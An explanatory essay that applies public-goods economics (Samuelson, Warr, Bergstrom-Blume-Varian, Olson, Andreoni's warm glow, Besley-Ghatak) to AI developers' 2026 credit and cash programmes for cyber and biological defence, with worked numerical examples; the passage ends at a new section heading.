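# Why voluntary funding of societal defence by AI developers falls short: the economics of private giving to public goods

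## What AI developers fund, and which parts of it are public goods

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Since early 2026, several of them have given money, model access and staff time to help other organisations defend themselves against harms that AI makes easier, chiefly cyberattacks but also engineered disease. Societal defence here means this protection of third parties and shared systems. The developers give voluntarily, and many of the people who benefit pay nothing. Economists' standard theory is that gifts of this kind add up to too little.

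A software flaw that came to light in early 2026 is a typical case. Anthropic ran a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, over the code of wolfSSL, an open-source library of ready-made cryptography code that programmers build into their own products. Billions of devices use it. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model found a flaw and built a working attack on it. An attacker could have forged the certificates that phones and browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and so run a fake bank site that customers could not tell from the real one.

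The firm that maintains the library, wolfSSL, says that Anthropic's findings led to eight entries in the public register of software flaws and to a corrected release, version 5.9.1. The firm was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other AI models, including Anthropic's Opus, but none had caught what Mythos Preview caught. Anthropic paid for the search, and wolfSSL paid for the new release. Everyone whose device runs that release is safer, though hardly any of them helped pay for either.

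### Public goods, free riding and the efficient level

The corrected release is close to what economists call a public good. One person can use such a good without leaving less for others, and a million more downloads of the code would take nothing from the people who already have it. The release also can't be withheld from people who don't pay, because anyone can copy the open code. A sandwich has neither property. A film in a half-empty cinema has only the first, because one more viewer takes nothing from the others but the cinema can turn away people without tickets.

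Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it, and it doesn't require bad faith. Suppose that 1,000 firms use a software library, that a week of expert security review costs $20,000, and that the first week lowers each firm's expected losses by $50. Together the firms gain $50,000, more than twice what the week costs. But no single firm would sensibly pay $20,000 to save itself $50. A large firm with far more at stake might buy a few weeks of review by itself, and the other 999 would benefit for free.

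How much review the firms should want as a group is a separate matter, and the economist Paul Samuelson settled it in 1954. A buyer of an ordinary private good stops when the last unit is worth to that buyer just what it costs. All beneficiaries use the same unit of a public good, so their benefits have to be added together before anyone compares them with the cost:

MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

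G is the amount of the good, n is the number of beneficiaries, MBᵢ(G) is the dollar value of one more unit to beneficiary i, and MC(G) is the cost of that unit. While the sum on the left exceeds MC(G), another unit adds more than it costs. Once the sum falls below MC(G), the group has bought too much. The efficient level is the amount at which the two sides are equal, so the last dollar spent brings one dollar of benefit to all beneficiaries combined. Samuelson wrote the condition in terms of a private good instead of money. The amounts of that good that each person would give up for one more unit of the public good must add up to the amount that society has to give up to produce it.

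Suppose in the example that each further week of review finds fewer flaws, and so saves each firm $3 less than the week before. The eleventh week then saves $20 per firm, or $20,000 in all, which just covers its cost. Eleven weeks is therefore the efficient level under the condition, but firms of this size deciding separately would fund no review at all. The condition counts a dollar of benefit the same whoever receives it, so it doesn't determine who ought to pay.

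Gifts can also change what others spend. One party's funding crowds out another's if it causes the other to spend less, and crowds it in if it causes the other to spend more. Both terms are clear only when one says whose funding affects whose. If free scans by Anthropic led wolfSSL to cancel its own monthly testing, Anthropic's gift would crowd out wolfSSL's spending, and the library would be less well defended than the size of the gift suggests. If the results instead persuaded wolfSSL to test more, the gift would crowd in wolfSSL's spending. The same can happen between a developer and a government agency, or between two developers.

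### The programmes, in cash and in credits

Most of what developers have promised since February 2026 is usage credits, which are prepaid use of their own models, rather than money. A recipient can use credits to have a model read code, but not to pay an engineer or buy a rival's product. Credits may also cost the donor much less than their face value. Cash and credits should therefore be listed in separate columns.

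OpenAI made the first of the commitments on 5 February, when it promised $10 million in credits through its Cybersecurity Grant Program to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The first recipients, named on 16 April in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which specialise in vulnerability research.

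The largest cash gift by companies came on 17 March, when the Linux Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other shared software projects, announced grants totalling $12.5 million. The seven donors are Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not among them. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind share a parent company, so the donors represent five corporate groups. Only AWS disclosed its share, $2.5 million. The donors pay into a pooled fund, and two security initiatives within the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage and spend it. By comparison, Alpha-Omega had until then made just over 70 grants, worth somewhat more than $20 million in total. The new money is meant to help maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, cope with a flood of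 machine-generated reports of flaws.

In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before any public release. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The launch partners include Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. The page lists prices of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes, so $100 million pays for four trillion tokens of reading or 800 billion of writing. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, but announced no further sum (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

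Two more credit programmes, of very different sizes, followed in August and September. On 21 August, Anthropic set up the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The fund is meant to fund patches for live flaws in widely used projects, automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and redesigns that make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants.

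On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its gated service of cyber models, together with training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI wants defenders to use the full amount by early March 2027, or about $5.5 million a day at face value. Priority goes to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, first in the United States and later in partner countries. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* states that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. The access may not be free, and OpenAI did not say how much of the price it would cover. An earlier offer, made after attacks on American water systems, promised the affected states and utilities up to $1 million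 in free credits, access and technical help.

| Date (2026) | Donor | Cash | Usage credits or subsidised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | none | $10 million |
| 17 March | Seven companies, through the Linux Foundation | $12.5 million | none |
| April | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | $4 million | up to $100 million |
| June | OpenAI Foundation (a separate body from the company) | more than $130 million in grants, only part of it for cyber and biological defence | none |
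| 21 August | Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | none | $35 million |
| 3 September | OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | none | $1 billion, including training and support |

Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the companies' cash totals $16.5 million and their credits total up to $1.145 billion, or about $69 in credits for every dollar in cash. Without OpenAI's $1 billion in credits, the ratio is about nine to one. These sums are rough because they combine promises with payments, and credits at list price with hours of training. They also rest on the assumption that Anthropic's $4 million is separate from its share of the March grant.

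Some programmes supply access or labour with no price attached. Since May, OpenAI has offered its GPT-Rosalind model to vetted developers and US government partners who work on biological defence and pandemic preparedness (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In September, Google opened its Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as limited access to Google's cyber defence tools for governments and trusted partners.

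The autumn announcements go further in this direction. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) started its Cyber Mission. One half sends models, threat research and on-site engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, sees this as going beyond just giving defenders a model. The other half, OSS Scanner, gives open-source projects regular free scans by Anthropic's strongest models. In November Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messaging app. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, the agents ran on Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google was then opening to paying developers and businesses.

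### The OpenAI Foundation is a separate donor

Press reports often don't distinguish between OpenAI the company and its nonprofit arm, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. For example, The Hill's headline *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* refers to grants from the nonprofit arm. The Foundation has its own board and programmes, and has committed $25 billion to health research and to what it calls AI resilience.

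The resilience programme is the part that concerns societal defence. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the Foundation in June 2026, Zaremba said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba did not say how much would go to each area. Only the biological and cyber grants clearly count as societal defence, so the total is an upper limit on what this first round gives to it, and the true figure may be far lower. At the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's essay as the latest item on AI resilience.

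Combining the company's credits and the Foundation's grants under the single name "OpenAI" would hide a difference in the conditions attached to them. A utility that accepts Daybreak credits becomes a user of OpenAI's models. In another programme, *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, which were free to choose any AI tool or none. Those grants went to community services, the arts and local journalism, so they are weak evidence of how the resilience money will work, but they show that the Foundation can give without directly winning customers for the company.

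### How public each item is

A programme's total funding does not show how much public good it buys, because the same amount of credit can pay for very different things. Glasswing's first month is an example. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, while testing Mythos Preview, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, its open-source browser. Anyone can use the safer version for free. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems. Its fixes protect Cloudflare first, then its paying customers and the people who visit their sites. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which saved money for the bank or its customer and hardly anyone else.

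Fixes to shared software are the closest to pure public goods, and AI developers have funded many of them. By late May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and OSS Scanner offers scans to any project that signs up. The libsignal proofs are also close to pure public goods, since every app that builds on the code inherits the guarantees.

Even in software security, the public good is the fix for a flaw rather than its discovery. Until a corrected version exists, knowing about a flaw helps an attacker at least as much as a defender. This is why the software industry by convention keeps new flaws secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. A donor that pays only for the search has funded an input to the fix, and many of the flaws that AI models have found are still unfixed. Users also have to install the corrected version before it protects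 them.

Maintainers' time is a scarce input. An hour spent on one report cannot be spent on the next, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. OSS Scanner sends its reports without prior human review, though only to projects that have opted in (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This speeds up delivery but leaves the checking to maintainers. The scan is free, but it takes up maintainers' time, which the cash from the March grant can pay for and credits cannot.

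Published knowledge is as open as shared code. OpenAI has released the architecture of its "Defense Factory", a system of AI agents that finds flaws and prepares tested fixes, so that others can adapt it. Anthropic has supported two public benchmarks that measure how well models can exploit flaws. Once such material is public, nobody can charge readers for it or keep attackers from reading it. Attackers' access would not matter for most public goods, but in defence it limits what a donor can sensibly give to everyone.

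Economists call a service a club good if only members can use it and it costs little more when another member joins. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which runs a Daybreak pilot with OpenAI, provides one by sending threat intelligence to thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. A warning that helps one water system helps the others just as much. The center could withhold it from non-members, so free riding is less of an obstacle than it is for open code.

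Model access for a single utility is further from a pure public good. It is excludable, because OpenAI decides which utilities receive it, and computing time that one utility uses is not available to another. But if a water company fixes a vulnerability in its control system, all the households it supplies are safer, and it cannot protect only some of them. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack on each one could affect more than 100 million people. Much of the benefit of access is public within the area or supply chain that the recipient serves.

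That mixture matters because a utility, unlike the volunteers behind an open-source library, bills nearly everyone it protects, so in principle it can charge for security as it charges for pipes. If a small water system remains exposed, the cause is more likely to be a tight budget, a lack of specialists or limits on what it may charge than free riding. A subsidy can help with all three. Free riding becomes a problem when the damage would spread beyond the utility's customers, for instance if a failure at one grid operator cut off power in the next region.

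Commercial products are mostly private goods, even when a defender pays for them with donated credits. Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for business customers, scans the customer's own code and suggests patches, and Anthropic charges its normal rates for it. The customer gets most of the benefit. Businesses that deal with the customer also benefit somewhat, since a break-in at one firm often gives attackers a way into others, but the customer has ample reason to buy the tool anyway. The more than 35 products and services that OpenAI's partners announced alongside the September commitment are also mostly private goods. Credits given to a security vendor such as Semgrep pay for a public good if the vendor uses them to repair open-source code, but for a private good if they only improve what it sells.

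Biological defence covers a similar range. Zaremba's list of priorities for the Foundation includes early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. Early warning of a new disease helps whole countries, and a government that publishes a warning cannot easily limit it to those who paid. Clean indoor air is a public good only for the people in the room. A mask is a private purchase that also protects people nearby. Access to GPT-Rosalind is similar to model access for a utility, in that OpenAI chooses the users. How widely the benefit spreads depends on what those users make and whether they publish it.

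The companies have earmarked $51.5 million for open-source security: the March grant, Anthropic's $4 million and the Defender Advantage Fund. That is about 4 percent of the roughly $1.16 billion they have promised in cash and credits. The share would be 14 percent if all of OpenAI's February credits and the Glasswing credits had also gone to open-source work, but the Cloudflare and bank examples show that not all of them did. Open-source maintainers can also apply for part of OpenAI's $1 billion, but OpenAI has set no amount aside for them, and water systems, grid operators, local governments and banks can apply too.

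## The view that voluntary giving must fall short

According to the standard theory, voluntary giving falls short even when developers care about cyber defence, know what their money buys and give the amount that best serves their own aims. Each donor stops giving when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit, regardless of how much that dollar would benefit everyone else.

### Three developers and one public good

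An example with invented figures shows how large the gap can be. Let G be total spending on societal defence, in millions of dollars, and suppose three developers could pay for it. The first values G at 10 ln G, the second at 6 ln G and the third at 4 ln G, also in millions. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each further dollar of defence is worth less than the one before. Every doubling of G brings the first developer the same extra benefit, about $6.9 million, but costs twice as much as the previous doubling. The rest of society values G at 180 ln G, the combined value to a great many utilities, hospitals, banks and households, each with a far smaller stake than any of the developers.

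A party that values G at a ln G gains a/G from one more unit of spending. Acting alone, the first developer would give until 10/G equals 1, so it would give 10. The second would stop at 6 and the third at 4. But each of them can see what the others give, and its best gift is then

gᵢ = max(aᵢ − G₋ᵢ, 0)

where aᵢ is 10, 6 or 4, and G₋ᵢ is the sum of everyone else's gifts. If the first developer gives 10, the second finds that 6 − 10 is below zero and gives nothing, and so does the third. The first then has no reason to change its gift either. Economists call this a voluntary equilibrium: a set of gifts at which no donor wants to change its own gift, given what the others give.

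| Party | Gift if it acted alone | Value of the next dollar when G = 10 | Gift in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | $1.00 | 10 |
| Second developer | 6 | $0.60 | 0 |
| Third developer | 4 | $0.40 | 0 |
| Rest of society | almost nothing each | $18.00 in all | 0 |

No other set of gifts would last. The first developer would gain by giving more if the total were below 10, and if it were above 10, at least one donor would be paying a dollar for less than a dollar of benefit and would cut back.

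Samuelson's condition sets the sum of everyone's marginal benefits, 200/G, equal to 1, so the efficient level is $200 million, and the voluntary total of $10 million is 5 percent of it. The first developer's share of all benefits is also 5 percent, 10 out of 200. These two percentages are always equal for the largest donor when benefits are logarithmic, and the stakes of smaller donors don't raise the voluntary total. Increasing funding from $10 million to $200 million would cost $190 million and bring additional benefits of 200 ln 20, or about $599 million.

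Free riding among the developers explains little of this gap. If the three acted as a single donor, they would give 20, where their combined benefit from another dollar falls to a dollar. They would still not give the other 180, because they do not receive the benefits that go to everyone else.

Concern for others would narrow the gap, but it would have to be very strong to close it. Suppose the first developer valued each dollar of benefit to others at ten cents. Its stake would rise from 10 to 29, and so would its gift. At fifty cents, it would give 105. It would give 200 only if it weighed other people's losses as heavily as its own.

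If a government now adds 5, paid for by taxes on the rest of society, the first developer still wants a total of 10, so it cuts its gift to 5. Each public dollar displaces a dollar from the developer, which economists call complete crowding out. Taxpayers now pay half of what the developer would have paid, and society is no safer. The result would be the same if the 5 came from a foundation or a fourth company. Another 5 of public money would reduce the developer's gift to zero. Only public spending beyond that would raise the total, so a government that wanted to reach 200 would have to pay all of it.

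Crowding out is complete in this example because the developer's demand for defence doesn't depend on its income. *Public Goods*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the standard model, derives the general rule for a lone donor. The donor cuts its gift by a dollar for each public dollar if its demand doesn't depend on its income, or if it pays the whole tax itself. If other people pay the tax and the donor wants more defence as its income grows, it treats part of the public money as extra income and cuts its gift by less than a dollar.

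### Neutrality: why it may not matter which donor has the money

Income does matter in a second example. Two donors have incomes of 60 and 40, and each divides its income between private spending and gifts to defence. Each donor's utility, the measure of how well off it is, equals its private spending multiplied by G. Since a dollar given is a dollar not spent privately, each donor does best when its private spending is equal to G. Its gift is therefore its income minus G. Adding the two gifts gives

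G = (60 − G) + (40 − G), so G = 100/3 = 33.3

The first donor gives 26.7 and the second gives 6.7. At that point, another dollar of defence is worth a dollar to each of them, or two dollars in all, so the total is too low. The efficient level of defence spending is 50, where it equals the two donors' combined private spending.

Suppose 5 units of income move from the first donor to the second, so that they have 55 and 45. Their joint income is still 100, and their total giving is still 33.3. The first donor cuts its gift by the 5 it lost, to 21.7, and the second raises its gift by the 5 it gained, to 11.7. Each still spends 33.3 on itself, so neither is better or worse off.

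Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that this holds whatever the numbers, even when donors have different tastes. At given prices, the total amount of the public good determines how much each donor wants to spend privately. Adding up the donors' budgets then gives one equation for that total, which includes only their combined income. A donor who would normally give away half of an extra dollar can therefore transfer income to one who would give away a tenth, or the reverse, without changing the total. Economists call this result neutrality.

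Three years later Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, set out the limits of the result and showed that, under weak assumptions, the game has only one equilibrium. A transfer among donors leaves the total unchanged if no donor loses more than it originally gave. Larger transfers can change who gives, and then the total changes too. In the example, the second donor gives 6.7 and can offset a loss of up to that amount by giving less. If it loses 20 to the first donor, leaving incomes of 80 and 20, it stops giving. The first donor then gives 40, and the total rises from 33.3 to 40.

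Making incomes more equal can therefore reduce the supply of a public good. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) list this in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* among the conclusions that startled economists in 1986. They also list complete crowding out, which follows from the same logic. A donor that pays 5 in tax towards defence has already given 5, so it reduces its voluntary gift by 5.

Laboratory evidence partly supports neutrality. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes an experiment in which researchers unexpectedly moved income between members of a group, sometimes towards equality and sometimes away from it. The groups' total contributions did not change, as Warr's theorem predicts, but individual members tended to adjust their contributions by less than the theory requires.

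Neutrality implies that if business customers move from one AI developer to another, and profit shifts with them, total defence stays the same as long as both developers donate before and after the move. The developer that gains customers may announce a bigger programme, but that would not be evidence of more defence overall, because the other developer would cut back by the same amount.

By contrast, total giving falls when profits move from donors to a non-contributor. With these preferences, a developer gives only if its income is above the total given, so a third developer with an income of 20 would give nothing in the example. If it takes 6 of income from the two donors, their joint income falls to 94 and the total given falls to 31.3. Defence loses about 33 cents for every dollar the donors lose. Meta did not contribute to the March grant to the Linux Foundation, so for that fund a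 shift of profits from Google to Meta would have this effect, unless Meta's higher income led it to join.

A transfer from non-donors to a donor can leave everyone better off, including the non-donors. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the theory, credit this finding to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. Suppose that one donor has an income of 60 and gives 30, while four non-donors have 25 each. If each non-donor hands the donor 1, the donor has 64 and gives 32. Each non-donor's utility rises from 25 × 30 = 750 to 24 × 32 = 768. No non-donor would hand over the money alone, because its dollar would buy only 50 cents' worth of extra defence. The gain therefore requires all four to act together, through the kind of collective decision that voluntary giving lacks.

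### Large donors carry small ones

The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When members of a group differ in size, the largest has the most to gain from a public good and may buy some of it alone. Smaller members then add little or nothing, because there is already more than they would have bought themselves. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. The first developer in the three-developer example is in the large member's position, since it pays the whole bill but receives only half of the developers' combined benefit.

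In the two-donor example, the richer donor has one and a half times the income of the poorer one but gives four times as much, which leaves each with 33.3 to spend on themselves. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), who study cooperation between countries, trace this "exploitation of the rich by the poor" to neutrality, which means that donors with the same tastes end up equally well off whatever they started with.

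Olson's argument also suggests that a group will provide more of a public good if its wealth is concentrated among the members who give. Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007) find in their own model that moving wealth from poorer members who give nothing to richer members who give raises the total amount of the good. Applied to AI, this would favour a few very profitable developers over many modestly profitable ones, at least for voluntary defence. That is a narrow test of a good industry, and it leaves out any extra danger from concentration.

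Becoming better at defence can also leave a donor worse off. *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) lets the cost of supplying the public good differ between donors. Suppose two donors have incomes of 50 each, and one pays $2 for the defence that the other can buy for $1. The high-cost donor gives nothing, keeps its 50 and benefits from the 25 that the other funds. If its cost then falls to $1, both donors give 16.7 and the total rises to 33.3. But the utility of the donor whose cost fell, which is its private spending multiplied by total defence, drops from 50 × 25 = 1,250 to 33.3 × 33.3 = 1,111. It gives anyway because giving is its best choice once the other donor has cut back.

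Neutrality also fails when donors' costs differ. Cornes and Hartley show that moving income from a high-cost donor to a low-cost one raises total provision and benefits every donor, provided they all keep giving. This exception could matter for AI developers, whose gifts consist mostly of usage credits. A developer with idle computing capacity can supply a dollar's worth of credits for much less than one that must turn away paying customers. The amount of defence society gets would then depend partly on which developer earns the profits.

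### Why larger groups do worse

The shortfall grows with the number of donors. If five equal donors share the income of 100 that the first two had, each has 20 and together they give 100/6, or 16.7. The efficient level is still 50. With n equal donors the total is 100/(n + 1), so 99 donors would give 1 between them. The total falls because each donor bears the whole cost of its own gift and relies on a larger number of others to give.

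New money is divided in the same way. Cornes and Hartley show that, with these preferences, an extra dollar of income for a group of ten donors raises total funding by 1/11 of a dollar, or about nine cents, and for a group of a hundred by about one cent. A dollar of public money raised from outsiders would have the same effect, because donors treat it much like extra income of their own. Crowding out is therefore almost complete in a large group of donors, even if none of them pays the tax.

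In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) applied this logic to a growing economy and found that the share of people who contribute falls to zero. Every potential donor has what Cornes and Hartley call a dropout value, the level of total giving at which that donor stops contributing. As the population grows, total giving rises past more of these values, until only the people with the highest dropout values still give.

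The two-donor example shows how this happens. There the dropout value is simply the donor's income, so a donor with 40 gives only while the total is below 40. Suppose that the economy grows by adding equal numbers of people with incomes of 60 and 40:

| People with 60 / with 40 | Who gives | Voluntary total | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | both | 33.3 | 50 |
| 2 / 2 | only those with 60 | 40 | 100 |
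| 10 / 10 | only those with 60 | 54.5 | 500 |
| 100 / 100 | only those with 60 | 59.4 | 5,000 |

The total given approaches 60 but never reaches it, while the efficient level grows in step with the population. In the last row, each of the hundred richer people gives 0.6, or one percent of their income. Someone with an income of 59 would also give nothing. When incomes vary smoothly, the donors narrow to a small group with the very highest incomes.

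There are only a handful of AI developers, so Andreoni's limit does not describe how they behave towards one another. It applies better to everyone who benefits from safer software, which includes nearly every firm and household with a computer. In that group, the theory predicts a few very large donors and many people who give nothing. The March grant fits this prediction, since five corporate groups paid for all of it. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because the same companies would also be the most likely donors if they gave to win customers or please governments.

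### Firms that compete on responsibility

Besley and Ghatak (2007), in *Retailing public goods*, modelled competition for customers who prefer to buy from companies that protect the public. They found that it leaves exactly the same shortfall as voluntary giving, even though developers could win these customers by protecting the public more.

Some customers in their model care about a public good and others are neutral. Each firm sells the same private product at unit cost c, and can promise to supply an amount θ of the public good with every sale, at a cost of α per unit. Firms can enter freely and compete on price. Two kinds of brand survive. One sells the bare product at price c to neutral customers. The other charges c + αθ, which just covers the cost of its promise, and sells to the n customers who care. If each of those customers values the total at f(G), competition settles where

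f′(nθ) = α

The left side is what one more unit is worth to a single caring customer. The same condition would hold if the customers donated themselves. Efficiency requires n f′(nθ) = α, which includes the benefit to all n of them.

Suppose 1,000 customers each value defence at 10 ln G, in thousands of dollars. Competing developers would supply $10,000 worth in all, or $10 per customer, while the efficient level is $10 million. If every developer included $100 of defence in each sale, a rival could include $90 and cut its price by $10. A customer who switched would save $10 and lose defence worth only about $1 to them. Other customers would have the same reason to switch, and contributions would fall back to $10 per customer. Besley and Ghatak show that somewhat higher standards would make every caring customer better off, but that firms have an incentive to undercut them.

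Public spending also displaces this kind of giving dollar for dollar, and so does a small legal minimum. If every firm has to supply a little of the public good, the firms that serve caring customers reduce their own contributions to match, and the total stays the same until the minimum is large enough to replace those contributions completely. A developer that can find software flaws more cheaply than anyone else still provides too little. Its lower cost, α, raises both the voluntary amount and the efficient amount, and with logarithmic benefits the ratio between them stays the same.

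Customers must also be able to trust the promise. Besley and Ghatak consider a firm that can keep the money instead of contributing it but, if exposed, would lose its caring customers for good. The firm keeps its promise only if doing so is profitable, so customers have to pay more than the contribution costs. If a cheating firm has a one-in-ten chance of exposure in each period, and values next period's profit at 90 percent of this period's, the effective price of the public good is 2.1 times its cost. The total in the example then falls from $10,000 to about $4,700. Outsiders cannot check how large a discount OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidised access involves, for example, so they have little reason to pay extra for it.

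Besley and Ghatak model a market in which competition drives profits to zero, because corporate generosity is hardest to explain in that case. They note that a firm with market power could spend some of its surplus on good causes. Few companies can build frontier models, so developers may have more room to give than the firms in their model, but market power doesn't give them a reason to do so. Besley and Ghatak add that the argument also applies to employees who accept lower pay to work for a responsible firm, and to investors who accept lower returns. An engineer who takes a pay cut for public safety bears the whole cut and receives a tiny part of the benefit.

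### What the results assume

The shortfall depends on fewer assumptions than neutrality does. It arises whenever donors choose their gifts separately, without a binding agreement to match gifts or share costs, and give less than full weight to the benefit to other people. The examples also assume that gifts add up, which is untrue of some kinds of defence.

Each donor in the examples also takes the others' gifts as fixed. According to Faias and colleagues, the total is higher than in the voluntary equilibrium if every donor believes that its own generosity will encourage the others. But in the standard model the others respond to a larger gift by giving less, so the belief would be wrong. The economist Robert Sugden looked for beliefs that donors' behaviour would confirm, and concluded that under reasonable assumptions such beliefs lead to no public good at all.

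Neutrality requires much more. The same donors must give before and after the transfer, face the same costs and care only about the total. As *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* points out, they must also ignore any effect of their gifts on the prices of other goods. That condition is doubtful for companies whose programmes could use a noticeable amount of scarce computing capacity. Donors must also know one another's incomes. According to *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, when incomes are private, each dollar of public money may displace less than a dollar of gifts, exactly a dollar or more.

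Warr's proof covers a single public good, but developers fund several. Faias and colleagues report that Cornes and Jun-ichi Itaya later extended the result to some cases with more than one. Suppose that one developer funds only software security, another funds only biological defence, and a third funds both. If income moves from the first to the second, the first gives less to software security and the second gives more to biological defence. The third can then shift its own money from biological defence to software security and restore both totals. Without a developer that funds both, the transfer would change how much of each defence society gets.

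Andreoni himself raised the most damaging objection. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni, 2007) states that almost 70 percent of households in the United States report giving to charity, and that total gifts exceeded $260 billion in 2005. The pure model, in which the share of donors falls to almost nothing in a large population, cannot be right about those households. Andreoni had already concluded in 1988 that the model had "little, if any, predictive power". *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (Bernheim, 1986) likewise found "untenable implications" in the assumption that people care about their own gifts only for what these add to the total. Andreoni revised the model by adding a warm glow, the benefit that donors get from the act of giving itself.

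The pure model should be least accurate for charity, because when millions of people give, each gift is a negligible part of the total and hardly anyone could be giving just to raise that total. A developer that contributes millions of dollars to a fund of $12.5 million can see what its money adds. The model may therefore describe a few large companies better than it describes households, although it still leaves out whatever else the companies get in return.

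Adding such a return weakens the predictions about neutrality and complete crowding out, but it does not necessarily remove the shortfall. Besley and Ghatak added one to their model and found the results essentially unchanged, since each customer still ignored the benefit to all the others. In the three-developer example, one more dollar of defence at the efficient level of 200 is worth only five cents to the first developer. To keep giving up to that point, the developer would need each dollar to bring in another 95 cents' worth of customers, reputation, political goodwill or satisfaction.

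## The view that developers gain enough from giving to give a lot

In the three-developer example, a developer benefits from safer software but gets nothing extra for having paid for it. Real companies may well care who pays, because a programme of free scans can bring in customers, please staff, impress a regulator or make a founder proud, and a rival that stays out gets none of this. If these gains are large enough, developers will give much more than the standard model predicts.

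### Warm glow

Andreoni built these gains into the standard model in two papers, *Giving with Impure Altruism* (Andreoni, 1989) and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990). The idea is older. Bishop (2018) traces it to Olson's 1965 book, and the phrase "warm glow" to the economist Gary Becker in 1974. In Andreoni's version a donor's utility is

Uᵢ = u(xᵢ, G, gᵢ)

where xᵢ is the donor's private spending, G is the total given by everyone and gᵢ is the donor's own gift. Because gᵢ is also part of G, a gift raises the donor's utility in two ways. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* sets this donor between two simpler ones: a pure altruist, who cares only about xᵢ and G, and a purely egoistic donor, who cares only about xᵢ and gᵢ. Andreoni's impure altruist cares about all three.

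The formula does not explain why anyone values gᵢ. The 1990 paper mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy as possible motives, as well as the pleasure of giving. In a later survey with Abigail Payne, Andreoni says the name "warm glow" is deliberately a little mocking, as a reminder that the concept is "something of a black box".

Suppose now that each of the three developers gains a further 5 ln g from its own gift g, in millions of dollars, on top of its 10 ln G, 6 ln G or 4 ln G from defence. Each gives until the two gains from another dollar add up to a dollar:

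aᵢ/G + 5/gᵢ = 1, so gᵢ = 5G/(G − aᵢ)

As a gift shrinks towards zero, 5/gᵢ grows without limit, so every developer gives something. Adding the three gifts and solving for G produces the middle column below.

| Party | Without warm glow | With warm glow | With warm glow and 5 of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Second developer | 0 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Third developer | 0 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
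| Government | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 22.1 | 25.6 |

The total more than doubles. The first developer gives slightly less than before, because the other two now pay for some of the defence it wants.

Public money also adds more to total funding when developers feel a warm glow from giving. Without warm glow, 5 from taxpayers led the first developer to cut its gift by 5. With it, the same 5 displaces only about 1.45 of the developers' gifts, or 29 percent, because a developer that let the government replace its gift entirely would lose the warm glow too. If the developers cared only about their own gifts, each would give 5 whatever the government did, and crowding out would be zero. Andreoni concluded more generally that when giving itself has some private value, neutrality no longer holds and crowding out is incomplete.

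But 22.1 is only 11 percent of the efficient 200. For the three developers to reach 200 by themselves, the coefficient in 5 ln g would have to rise from 5 to about 64, more than six times the weight that the most interested developer puts on defence itself.

### Should the glow count as a benefit?

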